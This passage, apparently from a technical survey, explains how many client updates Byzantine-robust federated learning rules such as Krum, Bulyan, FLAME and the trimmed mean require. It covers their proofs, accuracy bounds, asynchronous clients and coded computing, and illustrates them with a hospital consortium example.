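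3. If Krum selects a Byzantine update, its score is no higher than any honest score. It must then lie close to whichever of its own neighbours are honest.
4. For this to mean anything, the selected update must have an honest neighbour. Up to f of its m−f−2 neighbours may be Byzantine, so the proof requires m−2f−2 ≥ 1, or m ≥ 2f+3.

With f = 10, Krum needs 23 updates. With only 21, it would score each update by its distances to its nine nearest neighbours. If the ten Byzantine hospitals all sent the same vector, each copy would have nine identical neighbours and a score of zero. Krum would then select that vector even if it was far from the honest updates.

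Blanchard and colleagues left open whether 2f+3 was the minimum. Allouah and colleagues showed that a small change to the formula makes 2f+1 enough, so filtering in general does not require the two extra updates. Their version leaves out only the f farthest updates, so with 21 updates and f = 10, each score covers ten others. Ten colluding hospitals can supply only nine identical neighbours for any one of their vectors. The tenth neighbour has to be honest, and its distance raises the score.

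Krum applies a single update and discards those from all the other clients. Blanchard and colleagues suggested running Krum k times, removing the selected update each time, and averaging the k selected updates. Their proof for this version requires m−k > 2f+2, so with 30 updates and f = 10 the server can average at most seven. They also described a faster version that computes the scores once and averages the best-scoring updates, but they gave no proof for it. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault published one in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (2019). Their version averages m−f−2 updates, or 18 in this example, and the server still needs at least 2f+3 in total.

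### Why Bulyan needs 4f+3

Krum compares updates by their total distance, which can hide a large error in one coordinate. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million coordinates, the distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. A Byzantine update that matches one of them except for an error of 10 in one coordinate is also at distance 10 from it, even though that error is a thousand times the difference between the honest updates in that coordinate.

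*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argued that proofs of convergence are not enough, because training may converge to a bad model that the attacker has steered it towards. The paper introduced Bulyan, which combines Krum with a check of each coordinate.

The server first runs Krum repeatedly and moves each selected update into a pool, until the pool holds m−2f−2 updates. Then, for each coordinate, it finds the median of the pool and averages the values closest to that median, leaving out the 2f farthest. All f Byzantine updates may have got into the pool, so the pool needs at least 2f+1 members for its median to be safe:

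$$m-2f-2\ \ge\ 2f+1\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad m\ \ge\ 4f+3 .$$

The averaged values are also safe, because even if f members of the pool are Byzantine, the pool still contains more honest values than the number the server averages. Every averaged value is therefore at least as close to the median as some honest value. When the server makes its last selection for the pool, 2f+3 updates remain, which is the minimum Krum needs.

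For the 40 hospitals this is too many, since f = 10 would require 43 updates.

| Rule | Smallest m | For f = 10 | Largest f with 30 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | 2f+1 | 21 | 14 |
| Geometric median | 2f+1 | 21 | 14 |
| Krum, original formula | 2f+3 | 23 | 13 |
| Krum, as Allouah and colleagues changed it | 2f+1 | 21 | 14 |
| Bulyan | 4f+3 | 43 | 6 |

Whether Bulyan's protection is worth nearly twice as many updates depends on the attacker. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that Krum may be enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. To find the most harmful vector that Krum would still accept, an attacker has to collect all the honest updates and solve an optimisation problem in every round. They estimate that this takes about 10²⁰ operations for 100 workers and a billion parameters, assuming a precision of one part in a billion.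 But by their formula, a precision of one part in a thousand would take only about 10¹⁴ operations, which a modern graphics processor can perform in seconds, so the amount of computation the attack requires seems a weak defence.

### Keeping the largest group

Another approach is to cluster similar updates and keep the largest cluster. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) uses this to defend against backdoors. Earlier defences split the updates into two clusters and discarded the smaller, which threw away honest updates when there was no attack. An attacker could also plant several different backdoors at once, so that some poisoned updates ended up in the same cluster as honest ones.

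FLAME compares the directions of the updates and ignores their lengths, so an attacker gains nothing at this stage by scaling an update up. It groups updates that point in similar directions, using the HDBSCAN clustering algorithm. The server accepts only a cluster that contains more than half of all the updates and discards the rest. It then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length, averages the results and adds random noise to remove what is left of a backdoor. The median length is safe with 2f+1 updates, by the argument for single numbers.

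The clustering step is less safe. In *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapt FLAME for slow clients and state that the largest cluster can be taken as honest if the updates come from 2f+1 clients. But a majority of 2f+1 updates has at least f+1 members, and there may be only f+1 honest updates, in which case the cluster is free of Byzantine updates only if it contains every honest one.

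Suppose f = 2 and five updates of equal length arrive, so a majority has at least three members. The three honest updates point to 0°, 10° and 80°, and the one at 80° comes from a hospital with unusual patients. Both Byzantine updates point to −40°. The updates at −40°, 0° and 10° form a chain with no gap wider than 40°, while the hospital's update is 70° from its nearest neighbour. The clustering step therefore keeps four updates, two of them Byzantine, and discards the hospital's update. The average of the four points to about −18°, whereas the honest average points to about 28°. The three honest updates are the only group of three without a Byzantine member, and they are spread over 80°.

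A cluster of f+1 updates is guaranteed to contain at least one honest update, but the rest may all be Byzantine if they gather closely around it. To guarantee that honest updates outnumber Byzantine ones, the cluster must have at least 2f+1 members. FLAME's minimum cluster size is just over half of the m updates, so this requires m ≥ 4f. For f = 10, the server needs updates from all 40 hospitals.

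Extra updates also allow for honest outliers. With 30 updates and f = 10, at least 20 are honest and a majority is 16, so four honest hospitals can differ from the rest and the remaining honest ones still form a majority. Byzantine updates that resemble honest ones can still be grouped with them. Nguyen and colleagues accept this and intend the clustering to remove only the poisoned updates that deviate strongly in direction.

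FLAME did well in experiments that were far from the limit. In the tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients. Even if 29 of the 80 honest clients had been outliers, the remaining 51 would still have been a majority. Some poisoned updates got through the clustering step, but the noise reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. The results are good evidence for the complete defence at f = 20 and m = 100, but not much evidence for how it would do with 49 attackers among 99 clients, where the theory nominally still applies.

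Differences among honest updates are also a practical problem for language models. *FedGraph* (2026), a defence for fine-tuning them, uses HDBSCAN with a similar requirement on cluster size. Its experiments varied how many close neighbours an update needs to count as part of a dense region. The default is the loosest setting, because honest updates differ so much in this kind of training. As the setting became stricter, more attacks succeeded and the defence flagged more honest updates as malicious.

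### Why the updates must come from distinct clients

A server needs at least f+1 honest updates for any guarantee, one more than the Byzantine clients can send. If it cannot tell honest updates from Byzantine ones, it must collect at least 2f+1 updates to be sure that f+1 are honest. Some filtering rules need more.

This count assumes one update per client. If ten Byzantine hospitals could send eleven updates, they would hold a majority of the 21 updates and could set the median to any number. The server must therefore recognise each client and ignore repeated updates. Cox and colleagues specify 2f+1 updates, each from a different client, and their server records which clients have already sent one for each version of the model.

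Even if a server can recognise accounts, one attacker can open many of them, in what is called a Sybil attack. Digital signatures prove that an update came from a particular account, but not that two accounts belong to different people. If 1,000 honest phones take part in training and an attacker registers 1,000 fake ones, the two groups are the same size and no aggregation rule can tell which is honest. A hospital consortium can prevent this by checking who its members are. In an app that anyone can join, f has to include every account an attacker could create.

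A client can also gain extra influence without a second account. Federated Averaging weights each update by the client's number of training examples, but the server relies on the client to report that number. If most hospitals hold 10,000 scans and a Byzantine one claims a million, its update counts as much as those of 100 hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues therefore give all clients equal weight, so a clinic with 200 scans influences the model as much as a hospital with 200,000.

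## How accurate the filtered result is at 2f+1 and above

With 21 updates and f = 10, several rules satisfy Allouah and colleagues' requirement that the output stay close to the honest average. They call such a rule (f, κ)-robust. The requirement only asks for some finite κ, however, and a large κ allows a large error. It also holds for every κ above the smallest one that works, so the same rule can appear in different papers with different coefficients. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the smallest one as

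$$\kappa^\star(F)=\sup_{x_1,\dots,x_m,\ |S|=m-f}\ \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_m)-\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2}.$$

This is the squared error divided by the honest variance, in the worst case (the "sup") over all possible updates and all sets S that might be the honest ones. Since both are squares, κ = 9 means the output can be three times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update is.

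### The margin above 2f

Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can have a κ below f/(m−2f). Their proof uses an example in which m−f updates equal 0 and the other f equal 1.

1. The m−f zeros may be the honest updates. Their variance is zero, so the output must be exactly 0.
2. It is also possible that the f ones are honest and that f of the zeros are Byzantine. The honest updates are then f ones and m−2f zeros. Their average is f/(m−f), and their variance is f(m−2f)/(m−f)².
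3. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it still outputs 0. Its squared error in the second case is f²/(m−f)², and dividing this by the variance gives f/(m−2f).

With 21 updates and f = 10, suppose the server receives eleven zeros and ten ones, and outputs 0. If the honest updates are the ten ones and a single zero, their average is 0.91, so the output is off by 0.91 even though the honest updates almost agree. With 30 updates, the honest ones might be ten ones and ten zeros. The output is then off by 0.5, which is no farther from the average than each honest update is.

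| Updates m, with f = 10 | Margin m−2f | Smallest possible κ | Worst-case error, in multiples of the honest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 10 | at least 3.2 |
| 22 | 2 | 5 | at least 2.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 2 | at least 1.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | at least 1.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.5 | at least 0.7 |

(The honest spread is the square root of the honest variance.)

The 22nd update halves the bound, while the last ten updates in the table together only halve it once more. At m = 2f+1 the bound equals f, so a server that always waits for 2f+1 updates gets a worse guarantee in a larger system. With f = 100 and 201 updates, κ is at least 100. What matters is the Byzantine share δ = f/m, and *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) accordingly writes the bound as δ/(1−2δ). To make a given κ possible at all, the server needs

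$$m\ \ge\ \Bigl(2+\frac{1}{\kappa}\Bigr)f ,$$

which is 3f updates for κ = 1 and 4f for κ = 0.5. So 2f+1 updates make filtering possible, but accuracy comes from the margin above 2f.

A robust rule can be inaccurate even when nobody attacks. In the same example, suppose all 40 hospitals are honest, 30 send 0 and ten send 1. Their average is 0.25, but a rule built for f = 10 must output 0, because the ten hospitals that sent 1 could be Byzantine. Ten hospitals that share an unusual group of patients then have no influence on the model. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, cite the general result that even without an attack, a robust rule's coefficient is at least f/(m−f), which is one third in this example.

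### What the common rules achieve

Allouah and colleagues also proved upper bounds on κ for the common rules. In the table, r stands for f/(m−2f), and "Krum" means their version, which leaves out f updates instead of f+1.

| Rule | Proven κ | m = 21 | m = 30 | m = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6r(1+r) | 660 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1+r)² | 484 | 16 | 9 |
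| Geometric median | 4(1+r)² | 484 | 16 | 9 |
| Krum | 6(1+r) | 66 | 12 | 9 |
| No rule can do better than | r | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

These numbers are upper bounds, and the actual worst case may be milder. At m = 21 the trimmed mean keeps only the middle value in each coordinate, which makes it identical to the coordinate-wise median, yet the formulas give 660 for the trimmed mean and 484 for the median. Bareilles and colleagues lowered the factor of 6 in Krum's bound to about 5.83 and proved a lower bound specific to Krum. Together, these results place Krum's true κ at m = 30 between 2.3 and 11.7. They also gave the first bound on κ for the version that averages the m−f best-scoring updates, which is 9.7 at m = 30 and 5.8 at m = 40. The bounds are too loose for the table to be a good basis for choosing between rules at a given m.

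It is more useful for seeing what happens as the Byzantine share falls. Suppose 1,001 clients send updates and only one is Byzantine. Of the honest clients, 500 send −1 and 500 send +1, so their average is 0. The Byzantine client sends +1, which breaks the tie, so the median, the geometric median and Krum all give +1. The trimmed mean removes one value at each end and averages the remaining 999, which gives about 0.001. Allouah and colleagues use this construction to prove that κ for the median, the geometric median and Krum never falls below one third, however many honest updates arrive. For the trimmed mean, κ shrinks in proportion to f/m once m is comfortably above 2f. The trimmed mean is therefore order-optimal, meaning it matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses the same formula.

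The trimmed mean has this accuracy only if it trims enough values. If it removes nine values at each end and ten Byzantine clients send enormous numbers, one of those numbers stays in the average. Chen and colleagues prove that no finite κ holds in that case.

### Noise and momentum

Since κ multiplies the variance of the honest updates, a server can also gain accuracy by making those updates more similar. Honest updates differ because clients usually compute a gradient on a small random batch of their data, which adds noise, and because their datasets differ.

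Larger batches reduce the noise, and if the examples are independent, a batch four times as large has a quarter of the variance. Gupta, Liu and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning*, studied clients that all sample from one distribution, with a filter that discards the f longest gradients. In their convergence theorem, the remaining error is proportional to the noise variance.

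Momentum reduces noise by averaging over time. In each round t, client i sends

$$v_i^{t}=\beta\,v_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^{t},$$

where $g_i^t$ is its new gradient and β is a number just below 1. With β = 0.9, independent noise in the gradients shrinks to about a nineteenth of its variance, provided the model hardly moves in the meantime. The older gradients refer to older models, so the server has to take small steps. Gupta and colleagues had the server itself average each client's gradients in this way. In simulations with 40 clients learning to recognise handwritten digits, this improved the filters' fault tolerance.

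Neither method removes the differences between datasets. If a hospital treats mostly elderly patients, a gradient computed on all its scans still reflects those patients in every round. Byzantine updates can go undetected if they fall within the spread that remains among honest ones.

### The error that more rounds do not remove

Allouah and colleagues worked out what this means for a whole training run. In their basic setting, every honest client computes its gradient on all its data, so there is no sampling noise. The server takes steps of size 1/L, where L limits how quickly the gradients change as the parameters change. After T rounds it returns the model for which the combined update was shortest. That model, $\hat\theta$, satisfies

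$$\lVert\nabla \mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\hat\theta)\rVert^2\ \le\ 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,\bigl(\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta_0)-\mathcal L^{*}\bigr)}{T}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}$ is the average loss of the honest clients, $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathcal L^*$ is the lowest possible honest loss, and G² is the heterogeneity limit introduced earlier. The left side is zero at a model that no small change can improve. The second term on the right vanishes with more rounds, but the first remains as an error floor. For the trimmed mean with f = 10, this floor is 18G² with 40 updates and 48G² with 30. With 21 updates it is 1,936G², using the better of the two coefficients.

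Part of the floor is unavoidable, because for every algorithm that tolerates f Byzantine clients, there are honest datasets on which the squared gradient stays at or above a constant times (f/m)G². The trimmed mean's floor is of this order when m is well above 2f. If G is zero, the floor disappears for any finite κ, so even 21 updates would eventually lead to a good model if clients used full gradients and identical datasets.

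With random batches, Ruan and colleagues found a floor of order κ(σ² + G²), where σ² bounds the variance of the sampling noise. Momentum removes the σ² part and leaves κG². They also proved that these floors can't be lowered when κ is all we know about the aggregation rule. But their proof uses an artificial rule that makes the largest error κ allows in every round, so a particular rule such as the trimmed mean may do better.

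Their experiments separate the two effects. Seventeen honest workers trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. When the workers' data differed strongly and batches had 64 images, momentum made almost no difference, and all the robust rules did worse than plain averaging. When the data were similar and each batch was a single image, momentum brought the robust rules from much worse than plain averaging to close to it. With four Byzantine workers, strongly differing data and single-image batches, momentum helped under every attack tested, but the results still fell short of averaging only the honest workers' updates.

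### When 2f+1 is too few for training

The limit G² is often unrealistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a counterexample in which a model predicts an output as θ times the input. One client holds a single example with input 1 and output 0, so its gradient is θ. Another holds an example with input 0 and output 1, so its gradient is always 0. The variance between the two gradients is θ²/4, so no fixed G² can bound it for all θ.

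They therefore let the disagreement grow with the honest gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2\ \le\ G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

Under this assumption, a guarantee is possible only if f/m < 1/(2+B²), or

$$m\ >\ (2+B^2)\,f .$$

With f = 10 and B² = 1, the server needs at least 31 updates. With 21, B² would have to be below 0.1.

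The filter's squared error can reach κ times the honest variance, which now includes the term B²‖∇$\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}$‖². If κB² is 1 or more, the error can be as large as the honest gradient and cancel it, so the model stops improving even when it is far from a good solution. Substituting the smallest possible κ, f/(m−2f), into κB² < 1 gives the same condition on m. A server with 2f+1 updates can therefore limit its error in each round and still fail to train a useful model.

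Above the threshold, the loss that remains is also larger. For losses with a single minimum and a curvature of at least μ, *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that some honest datasets leave every algorithm at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{m-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

above the best honest loss. With 40 updates and f = 10, raising B² from 0 to 1 doubles this amount.

In one experiment, seven honest workers each held one distinct data point for a linear regression, and three Byzantine workers tried four attacks. The robust method still trained well. The newer assumption explains this result, whereas the older one, which needs a fixed G², gives no guarantee for this kind of regression.

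### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which the server can first apply to replace each update with the average of the m−f updates closest to it, including itself. The server then applies the median, Krum or another of these rules to the averages.

In the example with 1,001 clients, mixing replaces each update with the average of 1,000 updates. For an update of −1, the average includes all 500 copies of −1 and 500 copies of +1, so it is 0. For an update of +1, the average includes all 501 copies of +1 and 499 copies of −1, so it is 0.002. The median of the new values is 0.002, compared with 1 without mixing.

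In general, if a rule has coefficient κ, mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa'\ \le\ \frac{8f}{m-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

This falls towards zero as the Byzantine share does, so mixing makes the median, the geometric median and Krum order-optimal too. But mixing doesn't improve the guarantee for the 40 hospitals. With f = 10 and all 40 updates, it raises Krum's proven coefficient from 9 to about 27. The formula gives a lower coefficient than Krum's own only when fewer than roughly one client in ten is Byzantine.

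In experiments, mixing helped well beyond that range. Seventeen workers, four of them Byzantine, trained an MNIST classifier for 800 steps with momentum. The researchers divided the images very unevenly, so some workers had hardly any examples of some digits. They tried five attacks, repeated each run five times, and compared mixing with an earlier method called bucketing, which averages randomly chosen groups of updates before filtering. The table gives each combination's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

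| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Random guessing would score about 10%, and training without Byzantine workers reached 98%. Bucketing is weak in the worst case because one Byzantine update spoils its whole group's average. With groups of two, four Byzantine updates among 17 can spoil four of the nine averages.

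Mixing did not always help. Under one attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. The accuracies are the highest that each run reached at any step, and a server without trustworthy test data could not tell when to stop to get them. Still, mixing improved the worst case by a large margin for all four rules. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain this improvement better than their worst-case bound does.

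### Learning the weights

The trimmed mean gives equal weight to every value it keeps. If filtering removes the updates from most of the hospitals that have examples of a rare disease, equal weights leave that disease underrepresented. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, the server learns a weight for each client during training.

The server first combines the updates using the current weights and sends the resulting trial model to the clients, which return their loss and gradient on it. A client's weight rises if its original gradient points in the same direction as the combined gradient at the trial model, and falls if the client reports a high loss. The server keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights, sets the others to zero and caps the rest so that no client dominates. Each round therefore needs two exchanges with every client.

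The guarantee requires at least 2f+2 updates and assumes that no Byzantine update is longer than the longest honest one. The server can approximate the second condition by shortening long updates. The proven limit on the error is not very tight. With 40 updates and f = 10, the terms from differing data add up to about ten times the honest spread, while the trimmed mean's coefficient of 4.5 limits its error to 2.1 times that spread.

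The experimental results are better than this suggests. With 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, the method reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, when attackers flipped the labels of their data. The best competitor, Bulyan, reached 62.2%, although its proof would require 323 updates for f = 80. When the data was more uneven and attackers reversed their gradients, the method's lead was smaller, at 59.4% to 56.2%. Under an attack with subtler changes, it only matched the strongest competitors. The comparison did not include nearest-neighbour mixing, so it doesn't show which of the two methods handles differing data better.

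### When the server can recover the exact answer

For some datasets, Byzantine clients cannot move the final model at all. Suppose 22 clients each hold one point, up to ten of the points may be false, and the server must find the straight line on which all the honest points lie. The server looks for a line through at least twelve points. Any such line passes through at least two honest points, and two points determine a line, so it must be the right one. With 21 clients this fails, because the true line is only guaranteed to pass through eleven points, and a false line could also pass through eleven, ten of them false and one honest.

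Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, call the general condition 2f-redundancy. It holds if any m−2f honest clients have the same best models as all the honest clients together. They proved that, for convex, differentiable losses, the server can recover the honest minimum exactly if and only if this condition holds.

The condition is sufficient for the same reason as in the example. Any m−f clients the server might trust include at least m−2f honest ones, and those alone determine the answer. To see why some redundancy is necessary, suppose all clients are honest and the server outputs x. It would have to output the same x if client i were Byzantine but behaved as before. So x must minimise the total loss both with and without client i, which requires client i's own gradient at x to be zero. This applies to every client, so the honest clients must share a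 best model.

With 40 hospitals and f = 10, exact recovery requires any 20 honest hospitals to determine the same model as all the honest ones. With 21 hospitals, the 2f+1 minimum, m−2f is 1, so each honest hospital's data would have to determine the right model alone, and the hospitals would have no need to train together.

Researchers who use the idea of redundancy disagree about how often it occurs in practice. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) argues that it arises naturally, with high probability, in many applications. It holds automatically when all clients draw data from the same distribution and the loss is an average over that whole distribution. But *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* notes that clients rarely have identical distributions, and argues that exact recovery is extremely difficult, if not impossible,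 in realistic distributed learning. The second view seems more plausible for hospitals with different patients.

That paper also proves a version for data that are only approximately redundant. If dropping up to f clients from any group of m−f moves the group's best model by at most ε, a server can find a model within 2ε of the honest optimum. When ε is the smallest such bound, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below ε.

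## Silent and slow clients: why 2f+1 answers can require 3f+1 clients

A server that needs 21 updates must first get 21 clients to answer, and some clients never will. Let s be the number of clients the server does not wait for. It then acts on m = n−s updates, and since filtering takes at least 2f+1 of them, the system must have

$$n\ \ge\ 2f+s+1$$

clients. How large s must be depends on what the server can conclude from a client's silence.

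### Silence with and without a delay limit

In a synchronous system, every honest update arrives by the deadline, so a client that misses it must be Byzantine. If q clients are silent, the server has n−q updates, of which at most f−q are Byzantine. Honest updates outnumber the others if

$$n-q\ \ge\ 2(f-q)+1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ \ge\ 2f-q+1 .$$

If only Byzantine clients stay silent, and q of them do, the server receives n − q updates, of which at most f − q are Byzantine. It needs more than twice as many updates as there may be Byzantine ones, so n must be at least 2f + 1 − q. This is hardest to satisfy when q = 0, so n = 2f + 1 is always enough. For example, with 21 hospitals and f = 10, four silent Byzantine hospitals leave 17 updates, of which at most six are Byzantine. The number of updates then exceeds twice the possible Byzantine ones by 5, compared with 1 when every hospital answers,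 so the attacker gains nothing by keeping clients silent.

The server gains this margin only if it drops the missing clients and lowers its bound on bad vectors to six. Blanchard and colleagues' server, which replaces each missing vector with zeros, would still be filtering 21 vectors, up to ten of them bad.

Lowering the bound is dangerous if the delay limit is unreliable. Suppose the four silent hospitals are honest and an attacker has cut their connections. The server then allows for at most six Byzantine updates among the 17 it received, but ten of them, a majority, are Byzantine. Castro and Liskov warned of the same attack on replicated services. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) describes synchronous networks as common in many distributed environments, but this is less convincing for phones on home connections.

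In an asynchronous system, silence proves nothing, and Castro and Liskov's 1999 argument for replicas applies to the server as well. It can count on only n−f updates, and f of those may still be Byzantine because the missing clients may be honest but slow. The server therefore needs

$$n-f\ \ge\ 2f+1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ \ge\ 3f+1 .$$

With 31 hospitals and f = 10, the server acts on 21 updates. If the ten missing hospitals are Byzantine, all 21 updates are honest, but if the missing hospitals are honest, only 11 are honest. The server can't distinguish these cases, so it has to filter as if ten of the updates were Byzantine.

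Thirty hospitals would be too few to tolerate ten Byzantine ones (f = 10). Suppose ten send 0, ten send 1 and ten send nothing. If the server keeps waiting and the silent ten are Byzantine, the round never ends. If it acts, it has only 2f updates, split in a tie that no rule can break. Agreement among replicas has the same minimum of 3f+1, although a single server does not need overlapping quorums.

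Schneider's requester needs only 2f+1 replicas even when some are slow, because it stops waiting once f+1 answers match. A server can't use this rule when the honest updates all differ, so it has to decide beforehand how many updates to wait for.

Honest clients can also drop out, for example when a phone's battery dies. If up to h of them may never answer, the server is guaranteed only n−f−h updates. Then s = f+h, and the system needs n ≥ 3f+h+1. The same bound applies if the h clients would eventually answer but the server does not wait for them.

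A deadline that most honest clients meet can still reduce the number of clients needed. If engineers know that at most h honest clients will miss it, any further missing clients must be Byzantine, so n = 2f+h+1 is enough. With f = 10 and h = 5, that means 26 hospitals. If five are missing, they may all be honest, which leaves 21 updates, up to ten of them Byzantine. If eight are missing, at least three of them are Byzantine, so at most seven of the remaining 18 updates are Byzantine.

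| What the server can rely on | Smallest n | With f = 10 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every honest client meets the deadline | 2f+1 | 21 |
| All but h honest clients meet the deadline | 2f+h+1 | 26 |
| Every honest client answers eventually | 3f+1 | 31 |
| All but h honest clients answer eventually | 3f+h+1 | 36 |

### Errors and erasures

Error-correcting codes follow the same arithmetic. They add redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. A code's distance is the smallest number of positions in which two valid encoded messages differ. The receiver can repair any f wrong symbols and s missing ones if the distance is at least 2f+s+1.

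The simplest code repeats one symbol. With five copies the distance is 5, so the receiver can recover the symbol even if one copy is wrong and two are missing, because two of the three that arrive are right. A missing copy reduces the true symbol's lead by one vote, while a wrong copy reduces it by two because it also adds a vote for a false symbol.

In a synchronous system, a Byzantine client that stays silent causes an erasure, which takes one extra client to tolerate, instead of an error, which takes two. In an asynchronous system, the f clients that haven't answered may all be honest but slow, while f of those that answered may be Byzantine. Tolerating both the f erasures and the f errors takes 3f extra clients, or 3f+1 in total.

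In *DRACO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) used codes to train models on machines that can share data. In the simplest version, groups of 2f+1 machines each compute the same sum of gradients. The server takes the majority answer in each group and adds up the results. With f = 1, 45 machines form 15 groups of three. If s honest machines in a group might also fail to answer, the group needs 2f+s+1 members.

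A second version arranges the gradients in a circle. Each machine computes 2f+1 consecutive gradients and sends one weighted combination of them. The server can use these combinations to identify the machines that sent false ones. Both versions recover the exact sum, so the trained model is the same as it would be without an attack. Any scheme with this guarantee must compute each gradient at least 2f+1 times, on average.

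This approach requires extra computation. When five of 45 machines sent false gradients during the training of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, each machine computed for about 21 seconds per round instead of under 2. A whole round took about 68 seconds, compared with 254 for the geometric median and 30 for plain averaging. Most of the geometric median's time was spent on the server's own calculation, so a filter that needs less computation, such as the trimmed mean, would probably have been faster.

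*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) avoids making full copies of the data by dividing it into K parts and giving each worker a different mixture of them. Suppose the parts are the numbers 3 and 5, and the task is to square both.

1. The server draws the line u(z) = 3+2z, which has the value 3 at z = 0 and 5 at z = 1.
2. Six workers receive the values at z = 2 to 7, which are 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17, and square them.
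3. The correct squares lie on the curve (3+2z)², which any three of them determine.
4. If one worker is silent and another lies, four of the five answers lie on the true curve. A false quadratic curve shares at most two points with the true one, so even with the lie it passes through at most three answers.
5. The server finds the curve through four answers and reads off 9 at z = 0 and 25 at z = 1.

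For a computation that is a polynomial of degree D, the method needs

$$n\ \ge\ (K-1)D+s+2f+1$$

workers. The example has K = 2, D = 2 and s = f = 1, which gives six, whereas plain repetition would take four workers for each number, or eight. With a single part, the formula reduces to n ≥ 2f+s+1. Replacing K−1 by K+T−1 also keeps the data secret from any T workers who collude. In tests of linear regression on Amazon's cloud, the method was 6.8 to 13.4 times as fast as uncoded computation because it did not have to wait for stragglers. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Lagrange Coded Computing*, extended it by coding the data in several groups, which lets engineers trade communication against computation more freely.

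These methods require someone to distribute the data. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (Hard, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) points out that they therefore cannot be used in federated learning, where the server by design cannot access client data. The count of errors and erasures still applies, but a code restores a missing symbol, whereas a server that proceeds without a hospital's update never recovers its contents.

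### Choosing between 21 and 30 updates

With 40 hospitals and f = 10, an asynchronous server can set m anywhere from 2f+1 = 21 to n−f = 30.

If all ten Byzantine hospitals stay silent, the server can still go on without n−f−m honest ones. The margin that makes filtering accurate is m−2f. The two numbers always add up to the same total:

$$(n-f-m)+(m-2f)\ =\ n-3f .$$

In the hospital example, the margin and the number of honest hospitals that can be late add up to ten. If the server waits for m = 21 updates, nine honest hospitals can be late, but the margin is only one. At m = 25, both numbers are five. At m = 30, the margin is ten, which lowers the smallest possible κ to 1, from 10 at m = 21, but the server may have to wait for the slowest honest hospital in every round.

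In *Asynchronous Distributed Optimization with Redundancy in Cost Functions*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) simulated 20 honest clients and measured the time saved when the server ignored the last 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 updates of each round. Ignoring more updates kept reducing communication time, but the first few stragglers accounted for the largest savings. This favours waiting for a number of updates near the upper end of the range, unless many hospitals are slow. The server could also require 21 updates and then accept more until a deadline, as long as its filter still allows for ten Byzantine ones.

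*DisAgg* (2026), a protocol for adding up updates without revealing individual ones, considers a similar choice for 100 clients, ten of which have slow 3G connections. The server can wait for those ten, or raise its allowance for dropouts to 20% and proceed without them. A filtering server with the same allowance would set s = 20 and wait for 80 updates. Since the slow clients account for ten of the 20 allowed dropouts, f could be at most ten. If there were more Byzantine clients, they could prevent the server from ever reaching 80 updates by staying silent.

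### Slow clients with different data

A server that always drops the 3G clients leaves out the same people in every round. If lateness were random, the resulting errors would tend to average out. But when data are systematically missing, as *FLOSS* (2025) explains, the average of the gradients that do arrive is biased. Suppose a share p of honest clients is always late. If the fast clients' average gradient is $g_{\text{fast}}$ and the slow clients' is $g_{\text{slow}}$, the server's average is off by

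$$p\,(g_{\text{fast}}-g_{\text{slow}}),$$

even if it filters out every Byzantine update. The coefficient κ does not cover this error, because it compares the output only with the honest updates that arrived.

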